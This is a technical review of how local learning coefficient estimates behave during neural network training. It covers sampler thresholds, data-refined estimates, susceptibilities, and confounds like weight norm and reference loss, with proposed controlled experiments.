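If you drop all the modes weaker than some cutoff and take the nearest valid probability distribution, you get the effective distribution. The main theorem gives conditions under which estimates based on the real data and on the effective distribution are almost the same. Over the whole region that the sampler visits, switching between the two distributions must change the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates then very probably differ by less than about

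nβ·Q·A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2·nβ·B

Here Q limits the length of the gradient and M limits how fast the gradient changes, so no curvature can be larger than M.

The paper gives nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for experiments on Pythia-6.9B, and describes Q = 10 as reasonable based on gradients measured in other large models. If M were 20, the formula would give 10·A + 20·B, so patterns that change the gradient by less than 0.05 and the loss by less than 0.025 nats would change the estimate by less than 1.

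The theorem, however, requires M to be smaller than the curvature threshold, γ/(nβ). It therefore covers only the case where every direction is below the threshold and contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate. With the Pythia settings, M must be below 30. The paper cites a largest curvature of 150 in a trained ResNet and reports no measurements for large transformers. It suggests halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120. For the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the limit is only 4.6. The theorem makes it plausible that estimates ignore weak patterns, but nobody has shown that its conditions hold in the published experiments.

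If they hold, they could help explain why estimates behave well at checkpoints that aren't minima. A checkpoint may be close to a minimum of the loss on the patterns the model has already learned, even though the full loss still slopes downwards. The paper calls this more reasonable than assuming a minimum of the full loss, but doesn't claim to have settled the question. The effective distribution could then also change as the model learns, so estimates at two checkpoints on the same curve could refer to different distributions.

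The inverse temperature sets how weak a pattern can be and still count. Because nβ multiplies both A and B in the formula, a larger nβ requires smaller A and B for the same accuracy, so the cutoff must keep weaker modes. The two-group example shows the same effect as nβ rises from row to row with γ fixed.

| Threshold | Estimate, common group at p = 0.5 | Estimate, common group at p = 0.99 | Rare group's share before and after |
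|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 22%, then 71% |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 43%, then 60% |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 49%, then 52% |

At the highest nβ, both groups contribute almost fully to the estimate, and confidence hardly affects it. At the lowest nβ, the estimate depends mostly on whichever group currently has more curvature. According to the paper, researchers haven't yet thoroughly studied how temperature affects transformers, beyond choosing settings for the sampler.

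### Measuring one kind of data at a time

A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a distribution you choose, both to move the sampler and to calculate the estimate, so you don't have to guess which data dominate. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* and applied it to the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They sampled the weights of one attention head at a time and held the rest of the network fixed.

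First they replaced the usual training text with computer code from GitHub. They expected estimates to be higher for induction heads, because code repeats variable names and syntax, and lower for heads that had memorized common word sequences, because many of these sequences are rare in code. Both predictions held in the second layer.

In the same comparison, two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code. Wang and colleagues then looked for the tokens whose prediction worsened most when they disabled each head. For the head with the higher estimate on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. This check doesn't use the LLC, so it is good evidence that the difference between the heads is real.

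A second experiment used the predictions of a one-layer model as the data. Such a model can predict only simple sequences, so the estimate measures how much a head's weights matter for those. Early in training, these estimates were similar to the ordinary ones, but the two began to diverge around stage LM3, when the estimates for the memorizing heads in the first layer started to fall.

A change in a data-refined estimate led Wang and colleagues to suspect that these heads were switching from memorizing simple sequences to supporting heads in the second layer. To test this, they disrupted only the signal from the first-layer memorizing heads to a second-layer head that matches brackets. The loss on nested brackets rose, and the effect appeared at about the time the estimates had indicated, which confirmed the mechanism.

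Comparing the same head on two datasets keeps the weights identical, so a difference in the estimates can't come from the weight norm alone or from a different learning rate. It can still come from differences in confidence or slope, because code contains more tokens that are easy to predict and the checkpoint isn't a minimum of the loss on code.

Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee the values, but believe the estimates rank the heads correctly. But the ranking can also depend on the threshold. Suppose one head has 10 directions with curvature 10, and another has 100 directions with curvature 0.1. Their LLCs are 5 and 50. Baker and colleagues' settings give a threshold of 10, at which the estimates are 2.5 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0.01, they are 5 and 45. The higher threshold ranks the heads by how much a few steep directions matter for the loss, which may still be useful but isn't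 the ranking by LLC.

### Finding the data responsible

Running a sampler for every kind of data takes a lot of computation. Susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues introduced for language models, need only samples from the original data. A susceptibility measures how much a component responds to a small shift in the data. Let φ be the rise in the original loss when the sampler moves the weights of one component, such as an attention head. If you replace a small fraction δ of the training data with other data, the susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with δ, divided by nβ. Baker and colleagues prove that it equals

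−Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L is the loss on the original data, L′ is the loss on the other data, and Cov is the covariance over the samples.

Suppose that whenever a change in a head's weights raises the overall loss, it raises the loss on code even more. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility is negative. Adding code to the data would make the sampler sample such changes less often, so φ would be lower on average.

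Baker and colleagues link the susceptibility to the rate of change of a refined LLC, but the susceptibility's sign can be the opposite of what you would expect. For example, if code replaces 10% of the data, and the curvature in a direction at the threshold is twice as high on code as on the original data, the mixture's curvature in that direction is 10% higher. The estimate measured on the mixture then rises from 0.25 to 0.26. But φ still measures the loss on the original data, and the samples now stay closer to the checkpoint, so the estimate based on φ falls to 0.24.

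You can also calculate a susceptibility for a single token in its context, which *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes as the component's first-order response to giving that token sequence more weight in the data. Ranking tokens by susceptibility shows which ones a component's loss is most closely tied to. An average over all the data can hide these ties. For example, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a weight change that improves predictions on code, worsens them on poetry and leaves the total loss almost the same.

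Baker and colleagues calculated these numbers for every attention head in the small language model and looked for the main patterns of variation. One pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for all the heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second pattern distinguished the heads of the induction circuit from the others in all four networks they trained. It accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so the data most relevant to the best-known mechanism contributed very little to the total response.

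Hitchcock and colleagues found something similar in two physical systems. In the first, a transformer learned to fill in a 16-by-16 grid, site by site, so that the occupied sites formed a connected path from bottom to top. Most sites don't affect whether such a path exists, but they dominated the loss throughout training. The susceptibility for all the sites mainly reflected how well the model matched the different densities of occupied sites in its training data. When they counted the loss only at sites that had to be occupied for a path to exist, the result suggested that the model would learn about paths faster from sparser grids. When they retrained the model on different mixtures, it did learn faster from sparser grids.

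In the second system, a transformer predicted how particles in a box would move. The susceptibility of the attention heads to collisions changed sign when the model's error on colliding particles began to fall rapidly, but the susceptibility of the whole model stayed flat. A flat curve for the whole model is therefore weak evidence that no capability has appeared.

Retraining on different data can also show whether a pattern in the data causes a change. *Patterning* (2026) trained language models with repeated sequences, the kind that induction heads predict, at zero, one, two or four times their normal weight. It then calculated every model's susceptibilities using the original data weighting. The curves for repeated sequences steepened earlier in models trained with a higher weight. Since the evaluation data stayed the same, the difference must come from the models.

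Susceptibilities have the sampler's usual weaknesses. Baker and colleagues write that the effect of the sampler's settings is still poorly understood, and Hitchcock and colleagues didn't study that effect systematically. The absolute size of a susceptibility also depends on how far the new data differ from the old, so comparing sizes across different shifts is not very informative. Susceptibilities are most useful for choosing which data to examine with another method.

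### Checking for changes in scale and data

The first precaution is to use the same evaluation data and the same loss at every checkpoint, even if the training data or objective changes. Hoogland and colleagues did this, setting aside a million lines of text for sampling from the language model and generating a fixed set of about a million problems for the regression model. Above a certain size, the number of problems had little effect on the estimates. A change in the evaluation data therefore can't explain their curves, although the balance between parts of the same data can still shift.

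To see whether it has shifted, you can split the estimate by group at almost no extra cost. Run the sampler on the full loss as usual, but record the loss on each group separately. A group's contribution is

nβ × its frequency × (its mean sampled loss − its loss at the checkpoint)

and the contributions add up exactly to the estimate. In the two-group example, this would give 0.48 and 0.36 before the common group is learned, and 0.24 and 0.36 afterwards. You would see at once that the fall comes entirely from the common group.

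Making a separate data-refined estimate for each group takes more computation but removes the effect of frequency. With a threshold of 0.01, the estimate for the rare group alone is 0.48 both before and after, while the estimate for the common group alone falls from 0.48 to 0.25. These estimates don't add up to the total, since each comes from a different chain, but they are better for checking whether anything has changed in a rare group, because its low frequency no longer puts it below the threshold.

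A temperature sweep, which repeats the estimate at two checkpoints with several values of nβ, can show whether a fall comes from weak curvature. The sweep keeps γ fixed and reduces the step size as nβ rises. If the curvature has only weakened, the gap between the checkpoints should shrink at high nβ, as it does from 0.31 to 0.05 in the table. A higher nβ also amplifies slopes and excess loss, so it helps to repeat the sweep by lowering γ instead. If dividing γ by 10 and multiplying nβ by 10 give different estimates although the chains have settled, the checkpoint probably isn't at a minimum, or the loss isn't quadratic over the region the sampler covers.

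For classifiers, you can also calibrate the output scores by dividing them all by one number T, chosen separately at each checkpoint to minimize the loss on held-out data. This leaves every predicted class unchanged. Held-out data is important because on separable training data the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. You then estimate the LLC on held-out data too, where the calibrated network's loss has zero slope with respect to the overall scale of its scores.

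Dividing the scores by T after the final layer makes every weight affect them T times less, which divides the curvatures by another factor of T². If you instead divide the final layer's weights and biases by T, a network whose only change was that this layer grew by a factor of T returns to exactly its earlier state, and the estimate returns to its earlier value. If a fall in the estimate disappears after this calibration, growing scores probably caused it.

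Calibration with a single T can't correct for confidence that has grown in only one group. In the two-group example, the T that suits the common group would be wrong for the rare one. Replacing the loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own outputs doesn't help either, because it keeps the weight p·(1 − p). Splitting by group remains the better test in such cases.

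## How do published studies control for these causes?

Published studies control fairly well for random error and for accidents of a single training run, but much less well for weight growth, normalization layers or the reference loss. Hoogland and colleagues ran the widest set of checks, most of them on the sampler. None of the studies described here compares two training runs that differ only in whether a mechanism can form, which would settle whether the mechanism causes the change in the estimate.

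### Models with known answers

The most direct way to check an LLC estimator is to run it on a model whose LLC is known from theory. Lau and colleagues did this with 545 random deep linear networks of up to about 100 million weights. They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution and gave about half of the weight matrices a random lower rank, which makes a network more degenerate. The estimates followed the known values at every size, which rules out a large error that grows with the number of weights.

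These networks are easy cases for the sampler, though. With γ = 1 and the theoretical inverse temperature, the curvature threshold was between about 0.00001 and 0.0001, compared with 4.6 for the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied. The loss is also unusually steep, because standard normal weights multiply typical activations by about the square root of the width at every layer. So nearly all the directions that affect the loss probably have curvature far above the threshold, where the soft count is almost exact. Lau and colleagues also tuned the sampler separately for each range of network sizes. Each estimate is for a single network at a minimum of the loss, so the test provides little evidence about a curve of estimates over training.

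Lau and colleagues also tested the effect of weight scale in a small ReLU network. They divided one layer's weights by α, multiplied the next layer's by α, and varied α over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same within statistical error. But they had set the preconditioner by hand, using the known value of α. A preconditioner that exactly undoes the rescaling makes the sampler take the same steps as before, apart from the effect of the penalty, so this result is close to guaranteed. (The printed preconditioner has its entries the wrong way round for the printed rescaling, so the code presumably differs.) The test shows that a sampler can be made insensitive to weight scale when the scale is known and corrected for. The training curves in the same paper come from plain SGLD, which doesn't include this correction.

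*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses a model in which you can also see what the network has learned. The model compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them, and each input has only one active feature. The network assigns each feature a point in the plane, and for the solutions in the table these points form a regular polygon.

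| Solution | What the network does | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reconstructs five features, always outputs 0 for the sixth | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5+ | Reconstructs five features, outputs the average value for the sixth | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6 | Reconstructs all six features | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

You can get the LLC of the hexagon by counting the directions that change the loss and dividing by two. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, and rotating the whole polygon doesn't change the loss, so there are 17 such directions and the LLC is 17/2 = 8.5. In the first pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias can also change slightly without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

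During training, each drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimate, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The theory predicts these opposite directions, but they would also appear if the estimate only mirrored the reference loss, so the sizes of the jumps matter. Going from 5 to 5+ raises the LLC by 1.5, while the loss falls by only 0.007. Going from 5+ to 6 lowers the loss by 0.014, twice as much, and leaves the LLC unchanged. An estimator that tracks the LLC should therefore jump at the first transition and stay flat at the second. If nβ were 100 and the mean sampled loss stayed constant at the second transition, mirroring alone would raise the estimate there by 1.4, almost as much as the true jump at the first.

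This toy model also controls for some effects of weight growth. It uses the same matrix to compress and to reconstruct, so one layer can't grow while another shrinks to compensate, and it has no normalization layers. A transformer allows this rescaling and has normalization layers, so what works in the toy model may not work in a transformer.

### Checks on the transformer curves

Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model and their regression model with five seeds each, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. All five language models went through stages LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split into further stages. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5. These results rule out the stages being an accident of one run.

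Their sweep of the sampler's settings is good evidence that chains rarely diverged, failed to settle or escaped to a better minimum. But it doesn't test whether the trend over training depends on those settings, because the sweep they show comes from a single checkpoint of the regression model, at about step 27,000. At earlier checkpoints they tried only the settings they had chosen. Testing whether a rise depends on the settings would require sweeping them at checkpoints before and after the rise and checking whether the estimate still increases.

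The check on dataset size, which covered 1,024 to 524,288 regression problems, has a similar limit. The settings listed for this experiment correspond to a penalty of γ = 133 under Hoogland and colleagues' conversion, which is ten times the value used for the published curve. The result still makes it unlikely that evaluation set size drives the curve, but a stronger penalty would make most estimates less sensitive to the loss.

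The comparison with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, covers only the regression model. The curvature statistics revealed one of the four stage boundaries. The steepest directions dominate these statistics, so the many directions near the threshold could still have changed at the other three.

Hoogland and colleagues address the weight norm by plotting the norm of the whole network beside the estimate, along with the slopes of both curves. This helps to spot a simple relationship, but the total can hide changes in individual layers. In the language model, the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into token scores contain 76% of the weights, while the two attention layers contain 16%. If the weights are of similar size throughout, the total norm mostly describes those two matrices, and an attention layer could double in norm and barely affect the plotted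 curve.

To keep the model small, they cut the tokenizer's vocabulary from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000, which makes each pair of adjacent tokens more common. They think this may have made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent. Training a second model with a larger vocabulary would test this, but they don't report doing so.

### The one-layer model as a negative control

A negative control is a case without the supposed cause. If the effect still occurs, something else must be able to produce it. The one-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained for comparison looks like a natural negative control for the induction circuit. An induction head needs the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and a one-layer model has no earlier layer.

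The two models are well matched in many respects. They have the same width, number of heads per layer, vocabulary, training data, optimizer and constant learning rate, and the one-layer model has only 8% fewer weights. They also developed similarly at first. At step 900, both models came closest to predicting from bigram statistics, began to benefit from the positional embedding and started to improve suddenly on common n-grams.

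The one-layer model also has mechanisms, however. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such models as combining bigrams with "skip-trigrams", patterns in which the current token and an earlier one together predict the next token. The model therefore controls only for circuits that span two layers.

The most useful comparison of the two models would cover steps 8,500 to 17,000, when the two-layer model formed induction heads and its estimate rose by 8.62. If the one-layer model's estimate rose by a similar amount, the induction circuit wouldn't be needed to explain the rise. Hoogland and colleagues plot the one-layer curve, but their written comparison covers only early development and gives no number for this period.

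Even with that figure, you couldn't compare the two estimates directly, because the sampler settings differ. The one-layer estimates used γ = 300 and a step size of 0.003, while the two-layer estimates used γ = 100 and a step size of 0.001. The next table applies the formula for a quadratic direction to both sets of settings.

| Curvature | Contribution, one-layer settings | Contribution, two-layer settings |
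|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 0.59 |
| 50 | diverges | 0.65 |

With the one-layer settings, the threshold is 13.8 and the sampler diverges at a curvature of about 48, so there is hardly any range of curvatures in which a direction contributes close to 1/2. If a direction's curvature fell from 40 to 20, the one-layer estimate would drop by 2.3 but the two-layer estimate by only 0.12. This might explain the drop in the one-layer model between steps 400 and 900, although nobody has measured the curvatures there. Repeating the estimates at those two steps with a smaller step size would be a quick test.

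The one-layer and two-layer models aren't matched on loss either. The one-layer model can't form the circuit, so it would probably miss much of the two-layer model's improvement in loss in LM4. Since that improvement accounts for nearly all of the rise in the two-layer estimate, missing it should be enough to make the one-layer estimate rise less. A flat one-layer curve would therefore be consistent with the estimate responding either to the circuit or to any fragile gain in loss.

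The one-layer model gives useful evidence about the dip in LM3 because its estimate also dipped, shortly before a bump in the loss. If the two dips have the same cause, that cause can't be interaction between heads in different layers. The one-layer run is a weak negative control for the rise in LM4 and a somewhat better one for the dip in LM3.

### Grokking and other recent work

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracks the LLC estimate during training and tests the final estimate against a theoretical result. For networks of the kind it trains, with K hidden units and addition modulo p as the task, the paper derives an LLC of K·(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalizing solution. It finds that the final estimate does grow in proportion to both K and p.

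This test is less demanding than it looks, because the formula gives almost exactly half the network's 3pK weights (99.4% of half when p = 53). The experiment confirms that the estimate grows in proportion to the size of the network, but many other measures would too. For instance, the soft count gives twice the estimate for twice as many directions with the same mix of curvatures. The paper tests only proportionality because it treats the absolute values as correct only up to an unknown scale.

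The estimate also falls during grokking when the experiment is repeated with other training settings, so the fall isn't specific to one configuration. But varying the weight decay doesn't control for the weight norm, because the weights can still shrink in every run.

The study also measures the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run, counted only if the final validation accuracy is at least 95%. Higher learning rates lowered the peak in the estimate and made grokking less severe. The paper presents the link between the peak and the severity of grokking as an interpretation, which is appropriate because the learning rate can also affect the norm, the curvature and the excess loss.

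Two other studies from 2026 address causes that the earlier work left open. Cai compares several reference losses, corrects for mini-batch noise and weakens the penalty as the weights grow, but no one has identified a mechanism that forms during the late rise in those networks. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* controls statistically for the loss, checkpoint order and weight norm. This is better than plotting the norm and judging by eye, but it can leave some of the norm's effect behind because the soft count isn't a simple function of the norm.

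Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient for single attention heads, which adds a control that whole-model curves lack. Comparing the same head on two kinds of data holds the weights fixed. Because they sample only that head, growth in other layers can't change the size of the penalty relative to the head's weights. That growth can still change how steeply the loss depends on the head, for example by making a later layer amplify the head's output.

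### Which causes the controls cover

The next table summarizes the controls used for four sets of training curves: Lau and colleagues' curves for ResNet18, Hoogland and colleagues' curves for their two transformers, and the curves in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. "Controlled" means the design excludes the cause or a test showed that its effect is negligible. "Partly" means the study measured the cause or limited its effect.

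| Cause | ResNet18 | Language model | Regression model | Grokking network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler settings | Partly: calibrated, then fixed | Partly: tuned, then fixed | Partly: swept, rechecked at earlier steps | Partly: varied on one trained model |
| Weight norm | Not reported | Partly: total norm plotted | Partly: total norm plotted | Not reported |
| Normalization layers | Not reported | Not reported | Partly: learned weights tracked | Controlled: has none |
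| Learning-rate schedule | Partly: several rates compared | Controlled: constant rate | Not reported: rate rises, then falls | Partly: several rates compared |
| Reference loss | Partly: near zero in most runs | Partly: loss plotted | Partly: loss plotted | Partly: near zero after memorization |
| Mini-batch noise | Partly: tested on another network | Partly: seeds reused | Controlled: batch size varied | Not reported |
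| Loss scale and data | Partly: same data throughout | Partly: same data throughout | Partly: same data, squared error | Partly: same data, squared error |

"Not reported" means that a paper reports no control for a cause, though it may still describe the relevant setting. For example, Hoogland and colleagues describe the regression model's learning-rate schedule in full but don't test whether it affects the estimate. For ResNet18, the experimental details don't specify whether batch normalization was in training or evaluation mode during sampling.

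The studies in the table control least well for the weight norm and the normalization layers. None is marked "controlled" for the weight norm, and the only one marked "controlled" for normalization used a network without normalization layers. Controls for the reference loss also have gaps, but readers can often check its effect themselves from the published loss and nβ.

### Why more seeds don't remove a shared cause

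It is tempting to think that a result found in every seed must be a real property of learning. It may be, but a confound that acts in every run is just as repeatable. Suppose the estimate rises in run r by

M + C + e_r

where M is the part due to a mechanism, C is the part due to a shared cause such as weight growth, and e_r is a random error that differs between runs. Averaging over R runs divides the standard deviation of the error by √R, but M + C stays the same. If M is 2, C is 6 and the error has a standard deviation of 3, five runs give an average of about 8, with a standard error of 1.3. With 100 runs the standard error falls to 0.3, and the average is still about 8. You would know the total very precisely and still not know how much of it came from the mechanism.

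Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer language model ten times and found that the final estimates were very stable across runs, which shows that the initial weights and the order of the data have little effect on them. But all ten runs used the same learning rate and weight decay, and all ten estimates used the same γ and step size, so the experiment can't show the effect of these settings or of anything else the runs shared.

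*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also uses repetition, with models light enough to train many times for good statistics. It tunes the sampler for stability as well. Both choices reduce random error but don't protect against a shared cause, and a strong penalty can make an estimate stable by making it less sensitive to the loss.

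Multiple seeds are more useful if you look at how the runs differ. If the induction heads form at step 9,000 in one run and step 12,000 in another, and the estimate rises correspondingly later in the second run, the learning-rate schedule can't be the cause, because it is the same at each step in both runs. However, the loss falls when the heads form, and the norm may grow at the same time, so timing can't separate the effect of the mechanism from the effect of either one.

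### Coincidence and intervention

Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries from the estimate alone, so they couldn't adjust the boundaries to fit a known circuit. But the stages cover all of training, so every event falls into some stage. An event that coincides with a boundary is therefore more informative than one that only falls within a stage.

Some of those matches will happen by chance. An event placed at random between steps 100 and 50,000 on a logarithmic scale lands within 20% of one of the language model's four boundaries about a quarter of the time. With seven independent measures, the chance that at least one lands that close is about 85%. The real measures aren't independent, and the close agreement at step 900, which also appears in the one-layer model, is probably not luck. Still, a single match is weak evidence when researchers have tracked many measures.

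It can also be unclear when a mechanism forms. In the language model, the induction heads started to read from the outputs of first-layer heads near the start of LM2, well before the circuit's attention patterns developed in LM3 and LM4. Depending on the measure, you could match the same circuit to any of these three stages. The estimate rose in two of them and fell in the other.

Even if the estimate changes exactly when a new circuit forms, the cause may be the lower loss or larger weights that come with the circuit. Either could produce the same change without a new circuit.

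An intervention is stronger evidence because the researcher decides whether or when the mechanism appears, but it has to test the link between the mechanism and the LLC estimate. Hoogland and colleagues set the positional embedding to zero and showed that the model's predictions depended on it. Wang and colleagues disrupted the signal between two heads and showed that one head supported the other. Both experiments establish a mechanism, but they don't show how much it contributed to the LLC estimate.

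To test whether a mechanism affects the LLC estimate, you have to change the mechanism during training and then measure the estimate. The retraining experiment in *Patterning* comes close, but it measured susceptibilities instead of LLC estimates. Changing the training data can also change the loss and the norm, so an intervention needs to match these across conditions too.

### Checks for a new curve, cheapest first

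The compute needed for each check depends mainly on how many new estimates it requires. For the two-layer language model, one estimate takes 20 chains of 200 steps. If a sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step, one estimate uses 8% of the compute of a training run, or roughly half a GPU hour. The next table uses this figure to estimate the compute each check needs for a single rise or fall between two checkpoints.

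| Check | Cause it tests | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Split the change into reference loss and mean sampled loss | Reference loss | None |
| Plot the learning rate and the norm of each layer | Schedule, weight norm | Almost none |
| Measure the gradient norm at both checkpoints | Slopes | Almost none |
| Double the sampler's batch size, with nβ fixed | Mini-batch noise | 2 |
| Rescale both checkpoints, then fold their LayerNorms | Weight norm, normalization | 2 |
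| Branch and decay, with control branches | Excess loss | 2 |
| Repeat the estimates at five values of γ | Curvature near the threshold | 5 |
| Train with four more seeds, ten estimates each | Chance, schedule timing | 43 |
| Train three matched pairs, ten estimates per run | Whether the mechanism is needed | 65 |

Splitting the estimate by group of data also takes almost no extra compute, but you have to record each group's loss while the sampler runs, because you can't recover it from the average afterwards.

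You can stop early if a quick check accounts for the whole change. If rescaling removes only half of a change, the other half still needs an explanation. If the change passes every check except the last, a new mechanism is more plausible, but an unknown cause could still be responsible.

### Two matched runs

The decisive test compares two training runs with the same data, learning-rate schedule, loss and weight norms, where only one run can form the mechanism. If the estimate changes by the same amount in both runs, the change doesn't require the mechanism. If it changes only in the run that forms the mechanism, and by more than the spread between seeds, the mechanism is the best explanation.

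For the induction circuit, you could train a second two-layer model whose second layer decides where to attend using only the token and positional embeddings. This blocks the circuit because that layer's heads can't use the output of a previous-token head to find the right position. Unlike the one-layer model, this model has as many weights as the original, and it can start from the same initial weights and train on the same batches in the same order. You can also use identical sampler settings for both. To match the norms, you can rescale the checkpoints where this leaves the function unchanged, or scale the penalty and step size with each layer.

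The loss is the hardest to match, because the blocked model can't use the circuit to lower it. If the blocked model reaches the same loss later in training, you can compare the two models at that loss. Otherwise, you can plot each model's estimate against its loss instead of the training step. If both models follow the same line, the estimate gives no information beyond the loss. If the unblocked model departs from that line as its induction heads form, the gap measures what the circuit adds to the estimate. Existing data from LM4 suggest that this gap could be small.

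Grokking allows a cleaner comparison, because a network can fit its training data with or without learning the rule. You could train one network on modular addition and another on the same pairs of numbers with the answers shuffled once before training. The second network can memorize its answers but has no rule to discover. Both should reach a training loss near zero, so the reference loss would match. The inputs, the frequency of each answer, the learning rate and the weight decay would also be the same. With squared error, the curvature at zero training loss depends on the inputs and the weights but not directly on the answers, so shuffling the answers could affect it only through the learned weights.

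The two networks' weight norms could still differ, because the network that learns the rule may fit the data with smaller weights. You would have to compare checkpoints with equal norms in each layer, or scale the sampler with the weights. If the estimate then rises to a peak and falls by the same amount in both networks, generalization didn't cause the fall. If it falls only in the network that learns the rule, while that network's validation accuracy rises, the curve would be much stronger evidence of a change of mechanism than any published so far.
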